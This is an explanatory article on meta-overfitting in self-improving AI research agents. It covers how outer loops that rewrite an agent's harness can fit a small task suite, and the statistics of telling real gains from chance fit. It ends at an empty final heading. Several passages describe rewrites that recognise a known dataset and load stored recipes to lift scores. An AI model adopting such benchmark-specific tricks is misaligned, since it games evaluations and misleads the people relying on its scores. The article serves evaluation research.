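# Meta-overfitting in self-improving research agents: how many different tasks it takes to tell general improvement from fitting to a small suite

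## Self-improving research agents and how they can overfit

A self-improving research agent is an AI system that runs experiments and also rewrites the software that controls how it runs them. It tries each rewrite on a suite of research tasks and keeps the ones that raise its score. A single task can take hours of computing, so the suite is usually small, from under ten tasks to a few dozen. Meta-overfitting occurs when the rewrites raise the agent's scores on that suite, or on close copies of its tasks, without improving its general ability to do research.

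In statistics and machine learning, a model overfits when it fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. Meta-overfitting is the same problem one level up, where an agent's way of working fits the tasks it was developed on but does badly on new tasks.

### What a research agent does

A research task has three parts: a problem, a dataset and a metric. In one example from *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026), the problem is to judge how similar two texts are, the dataset is SICK, and the metric is a rank correlation. The agent writes a program that trains a model to judge the similarity, runs the program, reads the result and revises. In one of the agent designs that *AIRS-Bench* tests, the agent can draft a new program, debug a broken one or improve a working one. The attempts form a tree in which each node is a complete program, and a search policy picks the node to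 work on next.

The agent consists of a language model and the code around it, called the harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, list the harness's contents as prompts, tools, memory, verification routines and control logic. Lupidi and colleagues reserve "scaffold" for the search algorithm and "harness" for the system that runs it, while Wang and colleagues include both under "harness". In the kind of self-improvement discussed here, the language model stays fixed and the harness changes.

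### One round of self-improvement

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as two nested loops, which the paper's system, AIDE², runs.

The inner loop is the agent's work on one task. The agent starts from existing code, proposes an edit, runs it and reads a public score, then proposes another edit in the light of the earlier ones. It carries on until it has spent a fixed sum on model calls and computing, and then hands in one solution of its own choosing. A script scores that solution on private data that the agent has never seen. The agent goes through every task in the suite like this, and its grade is the average

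$$g(a)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\hat{x}_t),$$

where $a$ is the agent, $T$ the number of tasks, $\hat{x}_t$ the solution it hands in on task $t$, and $r_t$ the private score.

The outer loop modifies the agent itself. An improver, which in AIDE² is a second research agent that uses a stronger language model, reads the earlier versions and their grades and proposes a change to the code of the current best version. The changed agent then runs on the whole suite under the same budgets, and it replaces the current best version only if its grade is higher. The main run of AIDE² produced 99 proposed rewrites in eight days and kept seven.

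Both loops contain an improvement policy, a procedure that takes something with a score and tries to return a better version. A research agent is an improvement policy for task code, and an improver is an improvement policy for research agents. Because both are improvement policies, a newly discovered agent can serve as the improver, which is why people call the process recursive.

The agent cannot tune a solution to the private data because it cannot see that data. But every round uses the same selection tasks, which are the tasks whose scores decide which rewrites are kept. The improver in AIDE² also inspects the records of how each version performed on them. Facts about these tasks can therefore end up in the agent's code, even if the agent never sees a private data point. Fresh tasks are ones that played no part in proposing, selecting or tuning any version of the agent.

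### Three things that can overfit

A solution can overfit the visible data of its task. For example, an agent might design a loss function, the quantity that a model minimises in training, for image classifiers. It can test its ideas on two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but the final function might work well on both and poorly on a hidden third dataset, CIFAR-100. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use tasks like this in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* and report that the algorithms agents discover often do worse on the hidden datasets than on the known ones. There is a similar pattern in AIDE², where about a quarter of the rewrites that it graded and rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public scores but lost on the private ones. Some of those reversals are probably noise, since the grade also varies a little between repeat runs of the same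 agent.

A self-improving agent can overfit the tasks used to select its changes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) collect several cases in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a review of 114 studies of self-improving systems. The starkest comes from RRSI, a method that evolves harnesses under regularizers meant to keep them general. Without the regularizers, the evolved harness scored 92.8 on the tasks used to evolve it, the highest of any variant. It averaged 40.3 on benchmarks of a different kind, within a point of the original harness, so almost none of the gain transferred to them.

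More often, part of the gain carries over to other tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a system that evolves coding agents, went from 50.8% to 93.2% on its 60 selection tasks, and Chen and colleagues report gains of 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks outside that set. Those benchmarks differ from the selection suite in more than their specific questions, and scores on them may be harder to raise for reasons unrelated to overfitting. The drop from 42 points to about 12 may therefore overstate the problem by an unknown amount. *EMHO* (2026) studies harnesses for agents that navigate and handle objects. In several of its runs, later rounds held or raised the score on the search tasks while performance on held-out tasks levelled off or fell, although the final harnesses still beat the initial one on held-out tasks. Neither system is a research agent, but both were produced by a loop with the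 same structure.

An improver can also overfit to the agent it starts from or to one suite. For example, an improver that can only shorten prompts will do well on an agent that copies its entire history into every prompt, but it won't help an agent that already keeps its memory short. Chen and colleagues note a related result for STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer), a program that uses a language model to improve code, including its own. Its self-improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. This shows dependence on the language model rather than on a starting agent or a suite, and weaker models may simply be bad at the job, so the result is only suggestive.

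Meta-overfitting is overfitting of the agent or the improver. Ordinary overfitting is overfitting of a solution, which can be detected by testing the solution on hidden data from the same task. Srikanth and colleagues similarly distinguish first-order generalization, from a task's public data to its private data, from second-order generalization, from the selection tasks to benchmarks that never influenced the run.

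### Two rewrites with the same score

Suppose an agent averages 0.70 on a suite of ten tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. One rewrite of the agent adds a rule that recognises a well-known dataset by its column names and loads a recipe that happens to score well on it. The score on that task rises by 0.30 and the others stay the same, so the average rises to 0.73. Another rewrite replaces the full history in each prompt with a short summary of recent attempts. Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent can run more experiments on the same budget. Every task gains 0.03, and the average again rises to 0.73.

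Both rewrites pass the acceptance test by the same margin. On fresh tasks, the dataset rule adds nothing because the dataset does not appear, while the memory change should add about 0.03 wherever long histories are a burden. The two rewrites therefore have the same true gain on the selection tasks, $\Delta_{\text{sel}}$, but different average true gains over the wider range of tasks that people care about, $\Delta_{\text{fresh}}$, and the outer loop measures only $\Delta_{\text{sel}}$.

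The scores on individual tasks would expose this trick, since a jump on one task with no change on the other nine looks suspicious. But an outer loop that runs for a hundred rounds can pick up a different trick for each of the ten tasks, and together those tricks raise scores as evenly as a better memory would.

Real rewrites mix general and local changes. The final agent in the AIDE² run reads a compact summary of what it has tried, whereas the starting agent read everything, and this is about as general as a change can be. The final agent also contains a patch for one task's scoring script, which used to crash on all of its test cases whenever one of them failed. The patch fixes a real fault and exploits nothing, but it is of no use on tasks without that fault. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which components of the agent drive its performance, so the rise in the grade does not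 divide neatly into general and local parts.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of meta-overfitting is older than research agents. It comes from meta-learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) described a form of "task overfitting" in meta-learning and called it the memorization problem.

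The paper's main example is a system that estimates how far an object in a picture has been rotated. Each object is a separate task with its own reference position, which the system is supposed to work out from a handful of labelled pictures. If the training set has only a few objects, a network can memorise their reference positions, recognise each object and ignore the labelled pictures. It will do well on new pictures of the old objects, so an ordinary test for overfitting won't detect the problem. It fails on a new object because it never learned to use the labelled pictures.

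Yin and colleagues define the complete form of the problem as

$$I(\hat{y}^{*};\mathcal{D}\mid x^{*},\theta)=0.$$

Here $\hat{y}^{*}$ is the prediction, $\mathcal{D}$ the task's own training data, $x^{*}$ the new input and $\theta$ what the system retains from all earlier training. $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The formula means that, given the input and the trained system, the task's own data makes no difference to the prediction. One remedy is to design the tasks so that no single fixed model can solve them all, for instance by shuffling which label stands for which class from task to task. That is impossible where the labels mean something, as with drugs and symptoms, so Yin and colleagues penalise the amount of task information that the system stores in $\theta$.

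In a research agent, the harness corresponds closely to $\theta$, and the results of the agent's own experiments to $\mathcal{D}$. A harness that loads a stored recipe for a known dataset skips the experiments, just as the network ignores the labelled pictures. Meta-overfitting is broader than this, though. A harness can use every experimental result and still have a search policy that suits only tasks whose experiments take little compute, because all its selection tasks were of that kind.

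Goldie and colleagues argue that research agents have too few different tasks to learn from, and that anyone who trains an agent on the existing suites, or designs a new one around them, risks overfitting. To address this, they propose DiscoGen, a program that generates billions of such tasks.

### The size of existing suites

The counts below are from Goldie and colleagues. Lupidi and colleagues report the same counts in their comparison, which is the source of the other columns.

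| Suite | Tasks | Source of the tasks | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 | language-model pretraining and coding | 1–12 hours |
| MLGym-Bench | 13 | supervised learning, reinforcement learning, algorithmic reasoning | 1–12 hours |
| MLAgentBench | 13 | Kaggle competitions, papers, textbooks | 1–12 hours |
| AIRS-Bench | 20 | 17 machine-learning papers | over 12 hours |
| MLE-Bench | 75 | Kaggle competitions | over 12 hours |

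Research suites have few tasks because people must build each one by hand and agents must then run it, with an outer loop rerunning the whole suite for every rewrite of the agent. Lupidi and colleagues made about 100 tasks and kept 20, to keep the benchmark tractable and accurate. By contrast, SWE-bench, a test of software repair whose tasks take under an hour, has 2,294. In practice, research suites shrink further. MLE-Bench, for example, recommends a "lite" set of 22 competitions for those who cannot afford to run all 75.

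The task counts also somewhat overstate how varied the suites are. All 75 tasks in MLE-Bench are Kaggle competitions, in which entrants fit models to a given dataset. Goldie and colleagues object that such a suite measures skill at one type of problem. These tasks form a task family, a group so alike that success on one predicts success on the others.

### Diversity in training and diversity in testing

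Using varied tasks during self-improvement can help produce a general agent. Srikanth and colleagues chose varied selection tasks to favour general mechanisms over tricks that suit one task. This should work because the grade is an average. A trick that adds $\delta$ to one task out of $T$ raises the grade by $\delta/T$, while a general improvement that adds $\varepsilon$ to every task raises it by $\varepsilon$ whatever the size of the suite. The dataset rule above raised the grade by 0.03 on ten tasks. On 75 tasks it would add 0.004, while the better memory would still add 0.03. This holds only if the tasks differ, because a trick that helps on one task would help on all 75 if they were near-copies, and would raise the grade by about $\delta$.

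After self-improvement, an evaluator needs varied, fresh tasks to tell whether an agent is general. Testing on these tasks doesn't make the agent general. The evaluator needs them whether the agent improved on a narrow or a broad suite, because an agent may become general by luck on a narrow suite or learn a separate trick for each task in a broad one.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) uses tasks from several benchmarks in both training and evaluation. Each training batch mixes tasks from five benchmarks in different domains, so that an edit has to work for all of them. The evaluation uses held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks and, separately, five benchmarks that were not used in the first stage of training.

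Many studies of self-improving systems don't report results on fresh tasks, meaning tasks that weren't used for any selection. Of the 90 studies that call their own system recursively self-improving, Chen and colleagues found that 60% report such results. A human coder checked a random sample that included 22 of these studies and found that 45% did. Chen and colleagues think the 60% figure is too high. In 14 of the 90 studies, the evaluation tasks were also used for selection, for example to decide which version of the system to report. Tasks used this way are no longer fresh, even if the agent never trained on them.

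## Why repeated trials on the same tasks do not show generality

Running an agent many times on the same few tasks averages out the luck of individual runs, so its average score on those tasks gets steadier. But even a steady gain might be much smaller on other tasks, and repeating the same tasks won't show that.

### Two sources of variation in a measured gain

Suppose an evaluator compares an agent before and after a rewrite. Let one run mean that both versions attempt the same task once and the evaluator subtracts the old score from the new one. The gain in run $r$ on task $t$ is then

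$$d_{tr}=\mu+b_t+e_{tr}.$$

$\mu$ is the average true gain over all the tasks people care about, which is $\Delta_{\text{fresh}}$ in the earlier notation. The task effect $b_t$ is how far the true gain on task $t$ is above or below that average. The run noise $e_{tr}$ is the chance variation in a single run. Both have a mean of zero. The variance of $b_t$ is the between-task variance $\sigma_T^2$, and the variance of $e_{tr}$ is the run-to-run variance $\sigma_R^2$.

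Averaging over $T$ tasks with $R$ runs each gives

$$\bar d=\mu+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}b_t+\frac{1}{TR}\sum_{t}\sum_{r}e_{tr}.$$

If the tasks are independent draws from the wider range and the noise is independent from run to run, the variances add. The average of $T$ task effects has variance $\sigma_T^2/T$, and the average of $TR$ noise terms has variance $\sigma_R^2/(TR)$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{TR}.$$

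$R$ appears only in the noise term. As $R$ grows, that term shrinks towards zero, but $\sigma_T^2/T$ stays the same because every repeat on a task contains the same task effect. If a rewrite happens to suit task 3 unusually well, it does so in each of a hundred runs, and averaging those runs leaves $b_3$ unchanged.

For example, scores might run from 0 to 1, with $\sigma_T=0.20$ and $\sigma_R=0.30$. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is the typical size of the error in the average.

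| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | $\sigma_T^2/T$ | $\sigma_R^2/(TR)$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.118 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.0080 | 0.0002 | 0.090 |
| 30 | 3 | 90 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 | 0.048 |

Going from 15 runs to 500 on the same five tasks cuts the standard error by about a quarter. Using thirty tasks instead cuts it by more than half, with only 90 runs. With five tasks, the standard error can't fall below 0.089, however many times each task is repeated. If the measured gain were 0.10, a 95% interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.28 with five tasks and 500 runs, and from just above zero to about 0.19 with thirty tasks and 90 runs. The thirty tasks must be independent, since near-copies share their task effects and so count as fewer than thirty.

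The same formula holds for ordinary tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen "super-population" and derives this split of the variance. In one of his examples, two models answer 198 questions. The true difference between the models is assumed to vary across questions with a variance of 1/9, and each model's answers to a given question have a variance of 1/6. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By his formula, unlimited answers would reduce it only to about 6.6.

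Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, as the gain $d_{tr}$ does. This removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others for both models. It doesn't remove $\sigma_T^2$, because $\sigma_T^2$ is variation in the difference itself.

The relative size of the two variances depends heavily on the agent. The experiments in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) cover 432 combinations of conditions on scientific tasks, with five runs of each. About 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts was run-to-run noise rather than an effect of how the agent was configured. By contrast, in *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's partial-credit score was identical in all five runs on 48 of 50 computer-use tasks. More repeats of that test would add almost no information, and a reader could easily mistake the tiny spread between runs for precision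 about computer use in general.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that one agent's scores on 87 tasks had a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between repeats. These are variances of scores, not of gains, so they don't by themselves show that measuring a gain requires more tasks. An agent can score very differently on a hard task and an easy one, yet improve equally on both after a rewrite. To estimate $\sigma_T$, an evaluator has to run both versions of the agent and see how the difference in score varies from task to task.

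### Claims about these tasks and claims about tasks like them

The term $\sigma_T^2/T$ is irrelevant when the claim covers only the tasks tested. For example, a company might want an agent to speed up only five particular training pipelines. If it tests the agent on those five, the only uncertainty is run noise. With 100 runs per task, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.00018}$, or about 0.013.

A statistical analysis treats tasks as fixed when its conclusions cover only those tasks, and as random when the tasks are a sample from a larger population. The same data can support a strong conclusion about the tasks tested and a weak one about the population. With five tasks and 100 runs each, a measured average gain of 0.05 is almost four standard errors above zero for those five tasks, but only about half a standard error above zero for the population.

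The psychologist Herbert Clark named the confusion between these two claims in a 1973 paper, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, explain it with an imaginary brain-scanning study. Participants read three nouns ("chair", "house" and "tree") and three verbs ("run", "pay" and "speak"), and one brain region responds more to the nouns. A finding about six words would be of little interest, so the researchers report that the region responds more to nouns than to verbs in general. But if their analysis treats the participants as a random sample but not the words, it supports only the claim about those six words.

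*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes two experimenters who each pick their own nouns and verbs at random. One finds that people do significantly better on nouns, the other that they do significantly better on verbs. Each result may replicate perfectly with the same words. The results contradict each other only because both experimenters generalise to all nouns and verbs.

For a research agent, the tasks correspond to the words and the runs to the participants. Adding runs makes the fallacy worse. Suppose a rewrite has no average effect over the population of tasks, and an evaluator tests it on five randomly drawn tasks with the variances above but treats the tasks as fixed. A test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% then has an actual rate of about 20% with three runs per task and about 77% with 100. With the extra runs, the evaluator measures the effects on those five tasks very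 accurately and mistakes their average for a general gain.

Simulations in psychology show the same pattern. Westfall and colleagues compared the standard analysis with one that treats the stimuli as random, assuming moderate variation between stimuli. The second analysis reduced the standardised effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that in extreme cases the usual tests gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

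Recent work on agents has focused on run noise, with good reason, but its recommendations are easy to apply too broadly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, and warns that a single-run rise from 31% to 33% may be luck. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the power analysis for such experiments shows that it takes about 9 runs to detect a gain of two percentage points and about 36 to detect a gain of one. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs, as expected when run noise is the only source of error. These run counts therefore suit claims about the 500 tasks themselves.

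If the true gains varied between tasks with a standard deviation of $\sigma_T=0.20$, the between-task part of the standard error for a 500-task suite would be $0.20/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.9 percentage points. An average gain of one point over the wider population would then be barely larger than its standard error, even after thousands of runs. Most research suites have fewer than 25 tasks, which would make the error larger still.

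Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to study the reliability of tests, handles any number of such sources of variation. The analyst first names the object of measurement, the thing that the claim is about. The conditions that could have been different, such as the tasks or the graders, are called facets, and the range of conditions that the claim is supposed to cover is the universe. The reliability of a ranking is

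$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_o^2+\sigma_\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma_o^2$ is the variance of the objects' true averages over the universe and $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the variance of the errors that can change their order.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to 22 agent benchmarks. The data rank fixed pairs of a language model and a harness very reliably, with coefficients between 0.935 and 0.994. The coefficients are between 0.148 and 0.841 when the same kind of data are used to rank the language models alone, with the harness free to vary. The reliability of an evaluation therefore depends on which conditions the claim based on it is supposed to cover.

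They also prove a general version of the point about $R$, which is that adding more of one facet shrinks only the error terms that involve that facet. In their data, the neglected facet is often the harness. Each benchmark tests the models with only two or three harnesses, so even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks that use language models as judges, where adding test items does not reduce the errors specific to a judge.

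People build research tasks for which they can find data and a metric, rather than drawing tasks at random, and Miller's super-population is hypothetical. This is a valid objection to treating a suite as a random sample, but it doesn't justify the fixed-task analysis. The population behind a suite is something like "tasks that these builders might also have built", which is narrower than research in general. The standard error leaves out the gap between those two populations, so it is, if anything, too small.

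### Two agents with the same scores

The variance formula assumes that the tasks played no part in producing or selecting the rewrite. This is reasonable for fresh tasks, and even five of them give an unbiased, though imprecise, estimate of $\mu$. The assumption is false for selection tasks, because the outer loop kept the rewrite partly because it suited them. Their task effects therefore tend to be positive, and the average estimates $\Delta_{\text{sel}}$ instead. Averaging over more selection tasks still doesn't estimate $\mu$, although a larger selection suite may well lead to a better agent.

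An extreme case shows how little we can learn from scores on selection tasks. Agent $G$ has a general improvement, such as the better memory described earlier. Agent $M$ has a stored recipe for each selection task and otherwise behaves exactly like the original agent. Suppose the two agents have the same probability distribution of scores on every selection task.

Let $D$ be the scores from any number of runs on the selection tasks. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two explanations after seeing $D$:

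$$\frac{P(G\mid D)}{P(M\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid G)}{P(D\mid M)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(M)}.$$

Both agents produce $D$ with the same probability, so the first fraction on the right equals 1, and the odds remain what they were before the experiment, whether there are five runs or five million. More runs narrow the error bars, but an evaluator who began undecided should remain undecided.

Fresh tasks change the odds because $G$ and $M$ perform differently on them. Suppose that $G$ beats the original agent on 80% of fresh tasks, while $M$, which has no recipe for them, wins only half the time, by luck. Each win by the new agent on an independent fresh task then multiplies the odds in favour of $G$ by $0.8/0.5=1.6$, and each loss multiplies them by $0.2/0.5=0.4$. Eight wins on ten fresh tasks turn even odds into about 7 to 1.

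Real agents will rarely match so exactly. For example, a stored recipe might give steadier scores than a fresh search, and repeated runs would then show a difference in spread. But a general agent that checks its work carefully would also have steady scores, so an evaluator couldn't conclude much from them. Better evidence comes from checks that provide information another run of the unchanged task would not. The evaluator can read the agent's code, check whether the agent uses its experimental results at all, or rename the columns of a dataset and see whether the gain disappears.

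### Repeating the whole outer loop

The outer loop that produced the finished agent also involves luck. The improver proposes different changes each time the loop runs, and a change accepted early by luck can send the search in another direction. Rerunning the loop from the same starting agent with the same budget will probably produce a different agent, which may be more or less general.

A claim about the method, as opposed to one of its products, has to allow for this. Suppose the evaluator runs the whole loop $L$ times and tests each final agent on the same $T$ fresh tasks, with $R$ runs per task. The variance of the overall average gain is

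$$\frac{\sigma_L^2}{L}+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_{LT}^2}{LT}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{LTR}.$$

Here $\sigma_L^2$ is the variance between the final agents' average gains, and $\sigma_{LT}^2$ is the variance that arises because different final agents suit different tasks. With one loop ($L=1$), adding fresh tasks and repeats does not reduce the contribution of $\sigma_L^2$. If $\sigma_L=0.10$, the other values are as before and $\sigma_{LT}$ is set to zero for simplicity, one loop tested on thirty fresh tasks with three runs each has a standard error of 0.111. Four loops reduce it to 0.064.

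| What the evaluator repeats | What stays the same | What the evaluator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one agent on one task | The agent and the task | How large the gain on that task is |
| Tests of one agent on different fresh tasks | The agent | Whether this agent's gain extends to other tasks of the kind sampled |
| The whole outer loop, with each final agent tested on fresh tasks | The starting agent, the method and usually the selection suite | Whether the method regularly produces agents whose gains extend to other tasks |

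Anyone who claims that a method of self-improvement works has to account for $\sigma_L$, though someone who only wants to use the finished agent can ignore it, because the other agents the loop might have produced don't matter to them. In their review, Chen and colleagues separately require that a claim of repeatable gains from a loop be backed by at least two independent reruns of the full loop, each assessed outside the choices made during development. Repeat evaluations of one evolved system don't count. Only 22% of the 90 studies that call their systems recursively self-improving met this requirement, and 14% did in the sample that a human coder checked. An obvious reason is the time that reruns take, given that the main run of AIDE² took eight days.

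If four reruns of a self-improvement loop all raise the score on the same selection tasks, the method reliably raises that score, but all four agents may have learned tricks specific to those tasks. Testing the agents on fresh tasks can rule that out. Even then, if the reruns shared a selection suite, the result may depend on that suite, and only reruns with different suites can show how much.

### What repeats on one task are good for

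An evaluator should still use some runs to repeat tasks, because they need some assurance that a gain exists before asking whether it generalises. Andrew Gelman makes this point about psychology in *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*. He writes that a cautious reader may restrict a finding to the situation in which researchers observed it, but that often the finding doesn't hold even there.

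An agent's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, the same model scored anywhere from 0.000 to 0.679 on the same task, although every run started from an identical state. An evaluator could learn almost nothing about the gain on such a task from one run of each version. With $\sigma_R=0.30$, an evaluator needs about 71 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.10 on one task at the usual 5% significance level.

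Repeats also let an evaluator estimate $\sigma_T$. With one run per task, the observed gains vary between tasks because of both real differences and luck, and their variance is $\sigma_T^2+\sigma_R^2$. In the example this total is 0.13, so an evaluator who ignored run noise would estimate $\sigma_T$ as 0.36 instead of 0.20. A few repeats on each task give an estimate of $\sigma_R^2$, which the evaluator can subtract from this total.

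Finally, repeats make it easier to spot a trick like the dataset rule described earlier, which raised the score on only one task, by 0.30. After three runs per task, the standard error on each task's gain is 0.17, so a jump of 0.30 could easily be luck. After 100 runs it is 0.03, and it is clear that one task jumped and the others had no comparable gain. More runs won't help once the loop has a trick for every task, because they will only show that every task gained.

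## How picking the best of many candidates inflates the score

An outer loop grades many rewrites of the agent on the same suite and keeps the ones with the highest grades. Every grade is partly luck, and the rewrite with the highest grade was usually lucky as well as good, so its grade overstates its ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If the loop tries enough rewrites, the score can rise even when none of them improves the agent.

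### A loop in which nothing improves

Chen and colleagues calculate the size of the effect in an idealised case, the null loop, in which no rewrite changes the agent's true ability. The loop grades a starting agent and then $N$ rewrites, one after another, on a fixed set of tasks. It accepts a rewrite if its grade is higher than the current best version's. Each grade is the same true score plus an error, and the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

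The current best version always has the highest grade so far. The loop therefore accepts the $i$-th version it grades only if that version has the highest of the first $i$ grades. All $i$ versions are equally likely to have it, so the probability is $1/i$. The starting agent is the first version, and the expected number of accepted rewrites is

$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1}\frac{1}{i}.$$

With 99 rewrites, this is $1/2+1/3+\dots+1/100$, or about 4.2. With 1,000 rewrites it is only 6.5, because each new rewrite has to beat the highest score so far, which luck keeps pushing up.

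The version kept at the end has the largest of all $N+1$ errors, while the starting agent's error is zero on average. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected reported gain is $\sigma\,m_{N+1}$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal variables. For 99 rewrites the multiplier is $m_{100}=2.51$. If $\sigma$ is 0.04, the average reported gain is 0.10 even though nothing has improved.

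The gain disappears in an independent audit, a test that played no part in the loop's choices. An agent that was lucky on the selection tasks is no more likely than any other to be lucky on the audit, so the expected audited gain is zero. This holds only if the audit's errors average zero for whichever version the loop ends up with, which fresh tasks alone don't guarantee. If the same language-model judge grades the selection tasks and the audit, and it overrates long reports, a loop that learns to write long reports will appear to improve on both.

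The main run of AIDE² also had 99 proposals and kept seven. A null loop of that length keeps seven or more about 11% of the time, so the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence that any of them helped. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the spurious gain in a particular system by running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help.

### What repeats can and cannot remove

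The error in a measured gain comes partly from run noise and partly from task effects, whose variances were $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$ in the variance formula above. Suppose that $N$ rewrites all have an average true gain of zero over the tasks people care about, and that their errors are independent. The expected measured gain of the best-scoring rewrite is then

$$m_N\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{TR}}.$$

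Picking the best of many candidates inflates the score because the winner had lucky runs (run noise) and happens to suit the selection tasks (task effects). This chance fit is a real gain on those tasks, so $\Delta_{\text{sel}}$ is positive even though $\Delta_{\text{fresh}}$ is zero.

With unlimited repeats the run noise averages out and the formula reduces to

$$\frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{T}}\,m_N.$$

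The table uses the same values as before, $\sigma_T=0.20$ and $\sigma_R=0.30$, with 100 rewrites. The true average gain is zero in every row. Each source contributes to the winner's expected error in proportion to its variance.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Expected reported gain | Part from run noise | Part from chance fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
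| 5 | unlimited | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 50 | unlimited | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |

Repeated runs reduce the total inflation but increase the part that comes from chance fit to the tasks. When grades are noisy, the loop often picks a rewrite that merely had good runs. Repeats reduce that noise, and with exact grades the loop would always pick the rewrite that best suits its tasks. If no rewrite has a general benefit, that rewrite suits them best only by chance.

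The inflation grows slowly with the number of rewrites. The expected maximum $m_N$ is 1.54 for 10 rewrites, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so going from 100 to 1,000 rewrites raises the inflation by less than a third. Using ten times as many independent tasks cuts it by about two thirds.

Some rewrites are usually truly better than others. Suppose their average true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, and grades have no run noise. With five tasks, the best of 100 rewrites has an expected measured gain of 0.26, of which only 0.06 is general. With 50 tasks, the measured gain falls to 0.14, but 0.11 of it is general, so the larger selection suite yields a better agent and overstates its gain less.

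### Why real loops depart from the null loop

The null loop is a reference point. Its errors are independent, and in a real loop they are not.

Rewrites of one agent share most of their code and face the same tasks, so their grades tend to be too high or too low together. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the shared error cancels when the loop compares two versions, and the expected reported gain falls to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_{N+1}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves the gain. The expected number of accepted rewrites stays at 4.2 because it depends only on the order of the grades. Chen and colleagues point out that if the correlation is perfect, all the grades tie and the loop accepts nothing. Loops that require a minimum margin also accept fewer rewrites, and any rewrites that make the agent worse reduce the number with a realistic chance of scoring highest.

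These departures make the inflation smaller. But in a real loop each accepted rewrite is the starting point for the next one, so chance fits can accumulate. For example, a harness might have 100 optional settings that make no difference on average. On any single task, each setting raises or lowers the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the effects add up. If a loop measures each setting without error on five tasks and keeps only the best one, its expected gain on those tasks is about 0.02. If it instead tries the settings in turn and keeps every one that raises the average score on those tasks, it keeps about half of them and its expected gain is 0.36. The expected gain on fresh tasks is zero in both cases. The second loop's spurious gain grows in proportion to the number of settings it tries, far faster than $m_N$.

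The improver also bases its rewrites on what it reads about earlier runs. If it reads that the agent ran out of memory on task 4, its next rewrite may well address task 4. The errors of such rewrites may come from a different distribution than those of earlier ones, and the rewrites may fit the suite better than random ones would.

### Adaptive reuse of a test set

Statisticians call this problem adaptive data analysis. An analyst who fixes 100 hypotheses in advance and tests them all on one dataset can correct for the number of tests. The usual corrections no longer apply if the analyst looks at each result before choosing the next hypothesis, because the later hypotheses then depend on quirks of the same data used to test them.

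In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which lets an analyst reuse a test set by limiting what each test reveals. The analyst works freely on training data but queries the held-out data through an algorithm. If the two datasets give nearly the same answer, the algorithm returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. The noise keeps the analyst from learning the details of individual examples, and the held-out data stay useful for many more questions than they otherwise would.

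Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for machine-learning competition leaderboards. It publishes a new, rounded score only when a submission clearly beats the entrant's previous best. An entrant who makes tiny random changes and watches the last decimal place therefore learns little from most submissions.

Outer loops often reveal much more than this. The improver in AIDE², for instance, receives the earlier grades and the records of each version's work.

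### Less overfitting than theory allows

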